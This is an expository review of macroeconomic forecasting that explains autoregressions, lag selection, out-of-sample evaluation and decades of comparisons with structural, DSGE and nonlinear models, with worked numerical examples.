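# Why simple linear autoregressions are hard to beat in macroeconomic forecasting

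## How an autoregression forecasts and how forecasts are compared

An autoregression is a linear equation that predicts a variable from a constant and the variable's recent values. Economists use autoregressions to forecast inflation, output growth, unemployment and most other monthly or quarterly series that statistical offices publish. They also use them as a benchmark. Anyone who proposes a new forecasting method, whether an economic model, a nonlinear statistical model or a machine learning algorithm, usually has to show that it makes smaller errors than an autoregression.

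Beating an autoregression is harder than it sounds. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) calls it a familiar scene when an economist assembles a large panel of predictors, feeds it into a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and is "thoroughly defeated by a four-lag autoregression". The paper's own test on US data for 2007 to 2019 supports this only in part. The random forest could draw on more than 200 quarterly series, and its errors one quarter ahead were still 1% larger than the autoregression's for industrial production and 2% larger for housing starts. For unemployment they were 14% smaller. It is still puzzling that the autoregression wins as often as it does with five estimated numbers and no information about the rest of the economy.

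### The equation and a worked example

An autoregression with *p* lags, or AR(p), has the form

yₜ₊₁ = a + φ₁yₜ + φ₂yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚyₜ₊₁₋ₚ + εₜ₊₁

where yₜ is the value in period t, a is a constant, the φs are weights on past values, and ε is whatever the past values fail to explain. To forecast, one inserts the latest values and sets ε to zero. The constant and the weights come from ordinary least squares: of all possible values, the forecaster takes those that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the equation's predictions and what actually happened over the sample.

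An AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5 for a series with a mean of 2 has a constant of 1, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the latest value is 4, the forecast for the next period is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The forecast for the period after that uses 3 in place of the value not yet observed, which gives 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The next two forecasts are 2.25 and 2.125. Each step halves the remaining distance to the mean, so the forecast at horizon h (the number of periods ahead) is 2 + 2 × 0.5ʰ.

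The share of the series' variance that the equation explains shrinks faster than this. The forecast h periods ahead differs from the mean by 0.5ʰ times the current deviation, and variance squares that factor, so the share is 0.5 to the power 2h, which is 25% one period ahead, 6.25% at two and about 1.6% at three. The forecaster's typical error is 13% smaller than that of someone who always predicts 2 one period ahead, 3% smaller at two and less than 1% smaller at three. *Measuring predictability* (Diebold and Kilian, 2001) builds a general measure on this comparison, the ratio of the expected loss of a short-run forecast to that of a long-run forecast. With squared errors, the ratio here is 0.75 one period ahead. These figures assume the forecaster knows the coefficients exactly. If the series really does follow this equation, with unpredictable errors, no other forecast computed from its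 past can do better.

An even simpler forecast, the random walk, is that the variable will stay at its latest value. In the example, this forecast is 4 at every horizon. It is equivalent to an AR(1) with a constant of zero and a coefficient of one, so there is nothing to estimate. It is a poor choice for the series above because its mean squared error one period ahead is as large as that of always predicting the mean, and at long horizons it is twice as large. But if the coefficient were 0.95 instead of 0.5, the AR(1)'s typical one-period error would be only about 1% smaller than the random walk's, and having to estimate the coefficients could erase even that small advantage.

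How well the random walk competes therefore depends on how persistent the series is. For this reason, Marcellino, in *A benchmark for models of growth and inflation*, expects it to suit inflation better than GDP growth. Recent results are consistent with this. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), the random walk's last-value forecast performs "surprisingly well" for monthly inflation. For GDP growth, every model in *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) beats the random walk at every horizon, with errors between 64% and 77% of the random walk's. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because for a series with no persistence, predicting the mean every time already reduces the error to 71% of the random walk's.

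### How many lags

More lags always fit the past at least as well, so fit alone cannot settle the choice of p. Information criteria add a penalty for each coefficient. With n observations, k coefficients and a sum of squared residuals SSR, the two usual ones are

AIC = n ln(SSR/n) + 2k  
BIC = n ln(SSR/n) + k ln(n)

and the forecaster takes the number of lags with the lowest score. With 200 observations, an extra lag has to cut the sum of squared residuals by about 1% to lower the AIC (Akaike's criterion) and by about 2.6% to lower the BIC (the Bayesian one). The BIC therefore tends to select shorter equations.

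Whether the AIC or the BIC is better depends on whether the true number of lags is finite, which the forecaster does not know. If it is finite, the BIC will select it as the sample grows. If the influence of past values instead fades without a clear end, the AIC is better in theory, at least for some kinds of forecast. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tried both criteria on 170 monthly US series, alongside equations with a fixed 4 or 12 lags. Short equations did well for output, employment and other non-price series, but prices, wages and money needed long ones. Moving from 4 to 12 lags for the latter group cut the mean squared error of six-month-ahead forecasts by about a fifth on average.

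Practice has changed little since. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests language models on current economic indicators. Its single-series baseline uses the AIC to choose up to 12 lags and up to three moving-average terms, which are weights on the equation's own recent errors.

### Levels, differences and the unit root pretest

The forecaster first has to decide what y is. The level of GDP grows over time, so most researchers take its logarithm and difference it, subtracting each value from the next to get the growth rate. To forecast the level, they add the predicted growth rates to the latest observed level. Some series may need differencing twice. Economists disagree, for example, about whether to difference price indices once, which gives inflation, or twice, which gives the change in inflation. Many studies now follow the codes that prescribe a transformation for each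 series in FRED-MD and FRED-QD, two standard public panels of US monthly and quarterly data.

The choice between levels and differences affects long-range forecasts. An autoregression in levels pulls the forecast back towards a fixed mean or trend. An autoregression in differences does not, so a shock to the level today changes the forecast permanently. Differences are the right choice if the series has a unit root, meaning that shocks to its level never fade completely, as in a random walk.

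A unit root pretest uses the data to choose between modelling a series in levels and in differences. The basic test regresses the change in the series on its previous level. If high levels tend to precede falls, and the pattern is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, the forecaster treats the series as returning to a mean or trend and models it in levels. Otherwise the forecaster takes differences. Diebold and Kilian (2000), in *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, compared three policies for an AR(1) with a trend: always difference, never difference, or pretest. Pretesting routinely gave more accurate forecasts than always differencing. Whether it also improved on never differencing depended on the sample size, the horizon and how persistent the series was. In short samples, least squares tends to underestimate a coefficient close to one, so forecasts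 from a model in levels return to the trend too quickly.

Marcellino combined two treatments of the trend, three ways of choosing lags, and three ways of handling levels and differences, which makes 18 autoregressions for a single series. The term "autoregressive benchmark" can therefore refer to many models, and these can differ noticeably in accuracy.

### Forecasting several periods ahead

The worked example used an iterated forecast, which applies an estimated one-period equation repeatedly, feeding each prediction back in until it reaches the desired horizon. A direct forecast instead uses a separate equation for each horizon. To forecast two quarters ahead, it regresses the series on its values from two or more quarters earlier. In the example, the two-quarter equation has a constant of 1.5 and a coefficient of 0.25, so the direct forecast is 1.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, the same as the iterated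 forecast.

Iterated and direct forecasts differ when the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients or has the wrong equation. Suppose a series depends only on its value two periods ago. An AR(1) fitted one period ahead will have a coefficient near zero, so iterating it gives a forecast close to the mean at every horizon. A direct regression at two periods captures the relationship. The direct method is therefore more robust to a wrong equation, but if the one-period equation is right, iterating it uses the data more efficiently and reduces estimation error, the part of forecast error that comes from estimating the coefficients on a limited sample.

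Theorists had tended to favour the direct method because low-order autoregressions are unlikely to be exactly right. Marcellino and colleagues found that the iterated method usually does better in practice. They made forecasts from 1979 to 2002, re-estimating the models every month. The table gives the mean squared error of direct forecasts divided by that of iterated forecasts, averaged over the 170 series. A figure above 1 means that iterated forecasts were more accurate on average.

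| Lag choice | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

Most of the differences are small, as one would expect if they come mainly from estimation error, and they increasingly favour iteration at longer horizons. Prices, wages and money are again the exception. For those series, the direct method with 4 lags cut the mean squared error at 12 months by 13% on average. With 12 lags the advantage disappeared, so the direct method had been compensating for an equation with too few lags. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann's *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems* reaches a compatible conclusion from theory and simulations: iteration wins in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts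 may win when the equation misspecifies the dynamics.

### Testing forecasts out of sample

A model with enough coefficients can fit any history, so forecasters judge models on data not used to estimate them. In an out-of-sample test, each forecast uses only data dated before the outcome it predicts. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) is a careful example, with 123 monthly US series and an AR(1) benchmark.

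They begin in August 1999 with the data as published that month, which economists call a vintage. Statistical offices later revise their figures, so a test on today's data would give the models information that nobody had at the time. They estimate the models on data up to the previous month and forecast each series up to 12 months ahead, then repeat this with each month's new vintage until December 2024. They treat the figure available about six months after the month in question as the actual outcome, and leave out forecasts for January to June 2020 because the pandemic would have dominated the results. The procedure still involves a little hindsight, as they acknowledge, because the codes for differencing each series date from later, when the full sample was available.

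The estimation sample in this test is an expanding window, growing by a month each time. With a rolling window, the forecaster drops the oldest observation whenever a new one arrives, so the sample stays the same length. A rolling window adapts faster if the economy has changed, but the estimated coefficients are noisier. Researchers also differ in how often they re-estimate. Goulet Coulombe re-estimates every eight quarters, which saves computing time with slow algorithms.

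The usual summary of a model's forecast errors is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Dividing a model's figure by the benchmark's gives the relative error, and a value below 1 means that the model is more accurate than the benchmark. In the test by Carriero and colleagues, a factor model, which condenses the whole panel into a few common components and adds them to an autoregression, had a median relative error of 0.979 one month ahead and 1.007 twelve months ahead. Its error was typically about 2% smaller than the AR(1)'s at one month and slightly larger at twelve. Some papers, including the comparison of direct and iterated forecasts above, report ratios of mean squared errors without taking the root. These ratios make the same gain look about twice as big. For example, a relative error of 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of 0.90.

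The Diebold-Mariano test helps judge whether a gap of 2% could be luck. It estimates how likely one method would be to come out this far ahead in a sample of this length if the two were equally accurate in the long run. The test subtracts the model's squared error from the benchmark's at each date, then divides the average of these differences by its standard error. Suppose the average gain is 5% of the benchmark's mean squared error, and the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 60% of it. With 300 independent forecasts, the test statistic is about 1.4, which is significant in a one-sided test at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. With 100 forecasts, it is 0.8, and the same gain is indistinguishable from noise.

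In practice the differences are not independent, because two year-ahead forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of surprises. The standard error has to allow for this overlap. Carriero and colleagues adjust for it and also apply a standard correction for small samples. A statistically insignificant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. With around 300 forecast dates, they note, modest but persistent improvements in a single series are hard to tell from chance.

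### The nonlinear rivals

In an autoregression, a two-point fall in growth has twice the effect of a one-point fall, in booms and recessions alike. A nonlinear model lets the effect of a past value depend on its size or on the state of the economy. *Forecasting with nonlinear time series models* (Kock and Teräsvirta, 2010) describes the types that economists have used most.

A threshold model consists of two or more autoregressions, with a rule for switching between them. One equation might apply when last quarter's growth was below some cut-off, and another when it was above. A smooth transition model blends the two equations, with weights that change gradually as the switching variable rises. If the weights change very steeply, it is nearly a threshold model, and if they do not change at all, it is an ordinary autoregression. In a Markov-switching model, the economy moves between regimes,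 such as expansion and recession, with certain probabilities. The forecaster cannot observe the regime directly and infers from the data which one is most likely now.

A neural network, in the simple form common in this literature, adds several S-shaped functions of the past values to a linear equation. With enough of these functions it can approximate almost any relationship, but it needs many coefficients. A network with four lags and three such functions has 23 coefficients, compared with five for the AR(4).

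Forecasting several periods ahead is awkward with all of these nonlinear models. In a linear equation, one can replace a future value with its forecast and use the result to forecast the next period. In a nonlinear equation this gives the wrong answer, because applying a function to the average value of a variable generally doesn't give the average value of the function. If the forecast for next period is 3, with an error variance of 1, the expected value of its square is 10, whereas squaring the forecast gives 9. One can instead simulate many possible paths and average them, or use direct forecasts, as Stock and Watson did in their large 1999 comparison. The estimates can also be far off occasionally, so researchers often replace extreme forecasts. Marcellino substitutes the no-change forecast whenever a model predicts a larger change than any yet observed.

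Random forests and boosted trees are machine-learning methods built from regression trees. A regression tree sorts past observations into groups by successive yes-or-no splits (was unemployment above 6%? did building permits fall?) and predicts the average outcome of the group that the present case falls into. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each fitted to a different random selection of the data. Boosting builds small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees and adding only a fraction of its prediction to the total.

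Trees handle thresholds and interactions easily, but they can only approximate a straight line with a series of steps, and each step uses up observations. Goulet Coulombe therefore modifies boosting so that each round fits both a new tree and a one-variable linear regression, then keeps whichever better predicts the observations held back from that round.

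## What the comparisons found from 1972 to 2016

Single-series forecasts were compared with models of the whole economy before they were compared with nonlinear models. In the early 1970s, whole-economy models were the obvious alternative, and American economists had spent years building several of them.

### Rivals built on economic theory

A large econometric model is a system of equations, with one for consumption, one for investment, one for prices and so on. Economists draw on theory to choose the variables in each equation and estimate the coefficients from past data. A prominent example was the FRB-MIT-Penn model, a joint project of the Federal Reserve Board, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Pennsylvania. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) covers the work on it from 1964 to 1974.

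*The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972) compared that model's forecasts with those of Box-Jenkins models. To build a Box-Jenkins model, the forecaster differences the series until its mean looks stable, fits a few lags and perhaps a few moving-average terms, and revises the equation until the remaining errors look random. Without moving-average terms, the result is an autoregression in differences. The Box-Jenkins models forecast better overall in quarters outside the estimation sample, although each used only past values of the series it was forecasting.

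Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, also set out to compare the predictions of the quarterly models then available. Narasimham, Castellino and Singpurwalla, in *On the Predictive Performance of the BEA Quarterly Econometric Model*, compared the Bureau of Economic Analysis's model with a Box-Jenkins equation for gross national product, and cited a similar earlier test of the Wharton model. Studies like these helped make the Box-Jenkins method popular among academics during the 1970s.

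As Marcellino points out, an economic model can forecast worse than a time series equation without being incorrect. Central banks also want to know what would happen if they raised interest rates, and a single-series equation is no help with that. But the early tests made it difficult to justify the cost of a large model for forecasting alone.

Three decades later the same question arose about a much smaller piece of theory. The Phillips curve is the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low and to fall when it is high. Forecasters often build it around the NAIRU (the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), which is the unemployment rate at which inflation stays constant. In a simple form, the forecast is

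inflation over the next year = inflation over the last year + β × (NAIRU − unemployment)

If β is 0.5, the NAIRU is 5% and unemployment is 4%, inflation should be half a percentage point higher over the next year than over the last.

In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), Atkeson and Ohanian compared models of this type with the naive forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the last. The naive forecast is the equation above with β set to zero, so for the simple model the comparison tests whether estimating β improves the forecast. Over the 15 years they studied, starting in 1984, it did not. They tested a textbook equation, two models similar to ones the econometricians James Stock and Mark Watson had used, and the Federal Reserve Board's forecasts. None was more accurate than the naive forecast, and none predicted whether inflation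 would rise or fall any better than a coin flip.

Their benchmark was slightly stronger than a random walk in quarterly inflation because it averaged the last four quarters, which removes much of the noise in a single quarter. If the last four quarterly rates were 2%, 4%, 2% and 4%, a random walk forecast would be 4%, while their benchmark forecast would be the average, 3%.

The result was influential. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?* (2002) discussed it alongside evidence that the short-run Phillips curve is itself unstable. Later research found that this naive forecast's advantage depended on the sample period and the horizon, but Phillips curve forecasts have not beaten better single-series benchmarks on average since about 1985. One such benchmark splits inflation into a slow-moving trend and temporary noise, and lets the typical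 size of both kinds of shock change over time. Stock and Watson's *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* calls the performance of Phillips curve forecasts "episodic", because they do better than a good single-series forecast in some periods and worse in others. They tend to help when unemployment is far from the NAIRU. The evidence therefore favours forecasting inflation from its own past, but not necessarily with an autoregression whose coefficients stay fixed.

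The main modern alternative from economic theory is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. In these models, households and firms plan ahead, and random shocks, such as those to productivity and spending, push the economy off its normal path. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published the best-known version in 2007. It uses seven kinds of shock to explain seven observed series, and its prices and wages adjust slowly. Its forecasts compared well with those of the usual statistical benchmark, and some economists proposed using the model as the benchmark instead.

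Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, tested that proposal. They forecast US output growth, inflation and the short-term interest rate up to eight quarters ahead, using the data available at the time of each forecast. They estimated every model on a rolling 20-year window, then repeated the exercise with an expanding window. Their autoregression had at most two lags. The forecasts start in 1992 and stop before the financial crisis, which a model without banks or housing could hardly have predicted. The table gives the autoregression's error relative to the DSGE model's.

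| Horizon | Growth, rolling window | Growth, expanding window | Inflation, rolling window | Inflation, expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 2 quarters | 1.11 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| 4 quarters | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 8 quarters | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.55 |

With rolling windows, the autoregression forecast growth better one quarter ahead, and the DSGE model forecast it better at most longer horizons. The pattern was reversed for inflation. None of the differences for growth was statistically significant, but the autoregression's advantage for inflation was significant at most horizons from three quarters on. Gürkaynak and colleagues conclude that no single forecasting method is best and that none of the models they tried should be the sole benchmark.

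The choice of estimation window, which most readers would regard as a technicality, determined which model forecast inflation better. With expanding windows, the autoregression's error eight quarters ahead rises from about 0.27 to 0.40 percentage points, while the DSGE model's falls from 0.31 to 0.26. The paper describes the expanding-window results as qualitatively similar, which is hard to accept for inflation. A likely reason for the change is that an expanding window never drops the high inflation of the 1970s, so the autoregression's long-range forecasts return to a mean that is too high for the 1990s.

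The ranking also changed over time. The autoregression had a clear lead in one-quarter growth forecasts in the 1990s, but this lead had disappeared by the mid-2000s, when the DSGE model began to do better. For inflation, the DSGE model's relative performance worsened. Gürkaynak and colleagues suggest that it had an unfair advantage early on, since Smets and Wouters designed it to fit data up to about 2004. Using old data vintages does not remove this hindsight, because the model's structure already reflects later events.

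One of their less noticed findings is that the DSGE model had been beating a weak statistical benchmark. This was a Bayesian vector autoregression, which predicts each of seven variables from the past of all seven. With two lags such a system has 105 coefficients, so the forecaster pulls the estimates towards a prior guess to make them less erratic. For inflation one quarter ahead, its error was 2.66 times the DSGE model's, against 1.06 for the plain autoregression. Some of the DSGE model's reputation as a forecaster therefore came from being compared with this benchmark. Even a small vector autoregression with three variables was less accurate than the single-series equation for both growth and inflation at every horizon when estimated on rolling windows. Averaging the autoregression with six others, each of which added one predictor, gave almost the same errors as the autoregression alone.

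Even the most accurate models were far from ideal. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, each model's errors were predictable from its own forecasts. This was true of the autoregression as well as the DSGE model. In principle, a forecaster could have improved these forecasts by correcting the bias, but it is not obvious that anyone could have estimated the right correction at the time.

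### Nonlinear rivals

Neural networks entered this literature in the 1990s. They had a reputation from other fields but were known to fit noise. Swanson and White (1995), in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, tried them on nine quarterly US variables: nominal and real gross national product, consumption, corporate profits, industrial production, a corporate bond yield, inventories, net exports and unemployment. For each variable, they made 45 forecasts one quarter ahead and 45 one year ahead, covering 1982 to 1993, using only first-published data.

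The linear models included 21 fixed equations. One was the no-change forecast, five were autoregressions, and the other fifteen added lags of one or two other variables. Swanson and White also used an "adaptive" linear model, whose predictors they chose afresh before every forecast. The network was adaptive too. They started with a linear equation and added predictors one at a time for as long as the BIC improved. They then froze the linear part and added S-shaped functions in the same way, up to a maximum of five. If the first such function did not improve the BIC, the model remained linear, which protected it from the worst overfitting.

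The neural network had the best BIC in the estimation sample for every variable, as expected of the most flexible model. Out of sample, it had the smallest mean squared error only for net exports. It predicted the direction of change best in only 3 of 18 cases, all of them a year ahead. Re-selecting the predictors improved the forecasts, and Swanson and White attribute most of the improvement to this and little to nonlinearity.

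In their results, adaptive linear equations that included other variables often did best, ahead of the autoregression. The no-change forecast had the smallest squared error for three of the nine variables one quarter ahead. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is a quarterly survey of economists at banks, companies and universities. Its median forecast did not have the smallest squared error for any of the nine variables at that horizon, although respondents had more information than the equations used. With only 45 forecasts per variable, chance could easily have changed many of these rankings. A year ahead, formal tests found no significant difference in accuracy between many of the models.

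*A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* (Stock and Watson, 1998) provided a broader test of whether these results were typical. It compared 49 methods on 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1996, at three horizons, re-estimating the models as a forecaster would have done at the time. The methods used only the past values of the series being forecast and fell into four families: autoregressions, smooth transition autoregressions, neural networks and exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with steadily less weight on older ones.

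The best single method overall was an autoregression with a unit root pretest. According to an account of the study in the textbook *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics*, an autoregression of this kind, with lags chosen by the BIC, outperformed a range of neural networks and smooth transition models at the six-month horizon. It also typically improved significantly on the no-change forecast and on exponential smoothing. Many of the series were therefore predictable to a considerable degree, and a linear equation captured much of that predictability. Without this improvement, the good record of simple methods could have meant only that nothing was predictable.

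Stock and Watson could improve on the winner, however, by pooling it with forecasts from other methods. It may seem odd that adding worse forecasts should help. Suppose the autoregression's errors have a variance of 1, a nonlinear rival's have a variance of 1.1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The variance of the error of a simple average is

(1 + 1.1 + 2 × 0.8 × √1.1) / 4 ≈ 0.94

so the average has a mean squared error about 6% below the autoregression's, even though the rival's is 10% above it. The two methods make partly different mistakes, and some of these cancel. A nonlinear model can therefore lose every head-to-head contest and still contain useful information. The victory of the autoregression in this study is a victory over other single methods.

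The 215 series include obscure variables, which count as much as the important ones. Marcellino instead studied two that matter most to policymakers, US GDP growth and consumer price inflation, and compared 55 specifications over 1980 to 2004. Nineteen were linear (18 autoregressions and the no-change forecast), 21 had coefficients that varied over time or with the state of the economy, and 15 were neural networks. The table gives mean squared errors relative to an autoregression in levels with a constant and four lags. The middle column covers the models with varying coefficients, including smooth transition models.

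| Forecast | Best linear model | Best model with varying coefficients | Neural networks, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 quarter | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.01 to 1.87 |
| GDP, 2 quarters | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.01 to 3.15 |
| GDP, 4 quarters | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.08 to 5.25 |
| Inflation, 1 month | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.91 to 1.70 |
| Inflation, 3 months | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.84 to 1.47 |
| Inflation, 6 months | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.81 to 3.21 |
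| Inflation, 12 months | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.91 to 3.89 |

For GDP, no nonlinear model matched the best autoregression, which was the benchmark plus a linear trend, and every neural network did worse than the benchmark at every horizon. For inflation, Marcellino reports that the best nonlinear model reduced the loss by 5 to 15% relative to carefully specified linear models. In the table, the reduction is somewhat larger than this at long horizons. The mean squared error is 10% lower than that of the best linear model at one month and 22% lower at twelve months, which correspond to reductions of 5% and 12% in root mean squared error.

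The inflation gains came from an autoregression with three lags whose coefficients follow a random walk, changing slightly each month. In any given month, it is as linear as the benchmark. Marcellino reasonably counts it among the sophisticated models, but its success is better evidence that the behaviour of inflation changed over these decades than that this behaviour depends on whether inflation is high or low.

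There are also reasons to discount the gains somewhat. Marcellino compared 36 nonlinear and time-varying models with 19 linear ones, and picking the best model from each group after the fact favours the larger group. In a bootstrap test, which reshuffles blocks of the actual data to make repeated artificial samples, the advantage over the best linear model for inflation was only marginally significant. That advantage disappeared at horizons up to six months when he removed food and energy prices from the index, and mostly disappeared when he started the estimation sample in 1984 and forecast 1994 to 2004. In a further test on data as first published, the linear models again did better.

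Nonlinear models did this well only because Marcellino's rule replaced extreme forecasts with forecasts of no change. Without the rule, one extreme forecast could double an otherwise excellent model's mean squared error over the 98 quarters in his GDP comparison. If the model's typical error is 1, its squared errors sum to about 98, and a single miss of 10 adds about 100.

The rule applied to all models, but linear ones rarely needed it, so it favoured the nonlinear ones. Marcellino intended this, because he did not want a few estimation failures to bias the comparison against them. The rule is legitimate, since it uses only past data and any sensible forecaster would throw out a prediction of 40% growth, but it means that the figures describe nonlinear models whose forecasts have been screened for implausible values. Occasional large errors still remained. The smooth transition models and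 networks generally looked worse for GDP when he used a measure that penalises large errors more heavily than squaring does.

### The case for more careful specification

Timo Teräsvirta, Dick van Dijk and Marcelo Medeiros argued in *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions, and neural networks for forecasting macroeconomic time series* (2005) that these contests tested nonlinear models badly. Large comparisons had typically chosen a few nonlinear specifications in advance and applied them to every series, whether or not it showed any sign of nonlinearity, which no experienced modeller would do.

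A smooth transition model has coefficients for the point at which the economy moves from one regime to the other and for the speed of the move. If the true relationship is linear, there is only one regime and these coefficients have no correct value, so their estimates depend on accidents of the sample and can take almost any value. The strategy in Kock and Teräsvirta's survey therefore starts with a test of linearity. The modeller chooses a switching variable and fits the nonlinear model only if the test rejects linearity, and then tests the fitted model for remaining faults.

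Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros applied this approach to 47 monthly series from the G7 countries. For each type of model, they used a single procedure that adapted the specification to each series and to new data. The resulting smooth transition models generally gave more accurate point forecasts than linear autoregressions. These models also improved on smooth transition models with fixed specifications, which supports the claim that earlier studies had underestimated the method. Results for neural networks were mixed and depended on the method used to control the networks' complexity.

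This is the best evidence in the period for nonlinear forecasting from a series' own past, and it qualifies the verdict of Stock and Watson's larger study. Careful specification may not explain the whole disagreement, however. Marcellino let information criteria choose the lags and the switching variable for each series, but for GDP this generally did no better than a short fixed equation. That is a weaker safeguard than a linearity test, because it always produces a nonlinear model. Swanson and White's procedure could return to a linear equation, and their networks still gained little. The studies also covered different countries, variables and years, any of which could explain part of the disagreement.

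If the economy behaves differently under extreme conditions, a method that can approximate almost any relationship should be especially useful during an event like the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Kock and Teräsvirta tested this idea in *Forecasting performances of three automated modelling techniques during the economic crisis 2007–2009* (2014), using monthly industrial production and unemployment data from the G7 and four Nordic countries.

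They first had to deal with the coefficients inside a network's S-shaped functions, which make the network difficult to estimate. Following a proposal by Halbert White, they generated a large stock of these functions with the inner coefficients already fixed. Each function then acts as an ordinary predictor, so building a network only requires choosing predictors for a linear equation. They mainly compared three automatic procedures for making that choice, so the study is more informative about how to build a forecasting network than about whether to replace an autoregression with one. Any such procedure is also limited in a crisis, because a flexible function can approximate a relationship only where the sample contains observations, and very few months in the post-war data resembled late 2008.

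### Three different claims about the autoregression

Economists often summarise this history by saying that the autoregression is hard to beat. The phrase can mean that it is the best method on average, that rivals rarely beat it by much, or that no single rival beats it in every case. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The main evidence that the linear autoregression is best on average comes from Stock and Watson's 215 series. They found that one version, with a pretest, did better than other single methods that use only the past of the series, but pooled forecasts did better still. In the DSGE comparison, the autoregression was not the better of two methods for forecasting growth at most horizons. Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros found that a different method was best on average for international data. Averages can also hide differences between expansions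 and recessions, as Marcelle Chauvet and Simon Potter's work on forecasting output in recessions shows.

Most of the results for GDP growth fit the claim that the autoregression rarely loses by much. The claim is less secure for inflation, where the size of the loss depends heavily on which autoregression is used. In Marcellino's comparison, letting the coefficients drift cut the benchmark's mean squared error at twelve months by 43%, but another autoregression with fixed coefficients cut it by 27%. When Gürkaynak and colleagues used expanding windows, the DSGE model's inflation error eight quarters ahead was 35% smaller than the autoregression's. That is a large margin for this literature, but with a rolling window the autoregression would have been more accurate.

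The most modest claim, that no single rival beats linear autoregressions in every case, is also the best supported. The DSGE model forecast growth well at longer horizons but forecast inflation poorly with rolling windows. Drifting coefficients improved forecasts of inflation but not of GDP, and neural networks had isolated successes. Marcellino similarly reads the large US study, and his own earlier one for the euro area, as showing that linear models do best on average but that nonlinear models bring substantial gains for some series.

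An autoregression can be the best single method on average even if every series has a rival that beats it. Suppose each of three rivals has 0.9 times the autoregression's error on a different one of three series, and 1.2 times its error on the other two. Every series then has a rival that beats the autoregression by 10%, but each rival's average relative error is 1.1, so the autoregression is still the best single method for all three. A forecaster could do better only by knowing in advance which rival suits which series. The reversals that Gürkaynak and colleagues found between the 1990s and the mid-2000s suggest that past accuracy, the natural guide to that choice, can mislead.

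## First explanation: what can be predicted is small and mostly linear

One explanation for this record is that the autoregression leaves little room for other models to improve on its forecasts. Most of the change in growth or inflation from one period to the next may come from news that nobody could have foreseen, and a weighted sum of past values may already predict most of the rest.

*A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* takes roughly this view. One of its examples compares six-month-ahead forecasts of five US series between 1971 and 1996. None of the four nonlinear models, two neural networks and two smooth transition models, beat an AR(4) on every series. Their largest gain was an 11% smaller error for inflation, but an autoregression with a unit root pretest had an error 16% smaller. Information from other variables added little. A vector autoregression in all five series had errors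 between 6% smaller and 10% larger than the AR(4)'s.

### Wold's theorem and its limit

There is a mathematical reason to expect linear equations to do well. In 1938 the statistician Herman Wold proved a result about any series whose mean, variance and autocorrelations stay constant over time. Apart from a component that past values predict perfectly, such as a fixed seasonal pattern, one can always write the series as

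yₜ = μ + eₜ + ψ₁eₜ₋₁ + ψ₂eₜ₋₂ + …

where μ is the mean, each e is the error of the best linear forecast one period ahead, and the e's are uncorrelated with one another. Usually one can rearrange this into an autoregression with infinitely many lags, and an AR(p) with enough lags comes close to that. So even if a very nonlinear mechanism generates the series, there is a best linear predictor, and a forecaster who knew the coefficients could approximate it with an autoregression.

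Wold's theorem allows for a nonlinear predictor that is better than the best linear one. The e's are uncorrelated, so they have no linear relationship with one another, but they need not be independent. Lee, White and Granger (1993), in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, call a series linear in mean if its expected value, given the past, is a weighted sum of past values, and Wold's theorem does not require a series to have this property.

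A simple series shows how large the gap can be. Let

yₜ = eₜ + b·eₜ₋₁·eₜ₋₂

where the e's are now independent shocks with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. To find the correlation between yₜ and yₜ₋₁, multiply the two expressions together and take the average. Every term in the product contains at least one shock that appears only once, and since that shock is independent of the others and averages zero, so does the term. The same happens at every other lag. The series has no autocorrelation at all, every coefficient in an autoregression is zero, and the best linear forecast is always the mean.

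But the series is predictable. Once eₜ and eₜ₋₁ have occurred, the expected value of yₜ₊₁ is b·eₜ·eₜ₋₁. With b = 0.5, two shocks of 2 in a row give a forecast of 2, as do two shocks of −2, while one of each gives −2. The variance of y is 1 + b² = 1.25, of which the forecast accounts for 0.25, or 20%. The typical error is therefore √(1/1.25) ≈ 0.89 times the autoregression's. The forecaster has to work out the shocks from past values of y, which is feasible only if b is small enough. The forecaster also has to think to look at their product.

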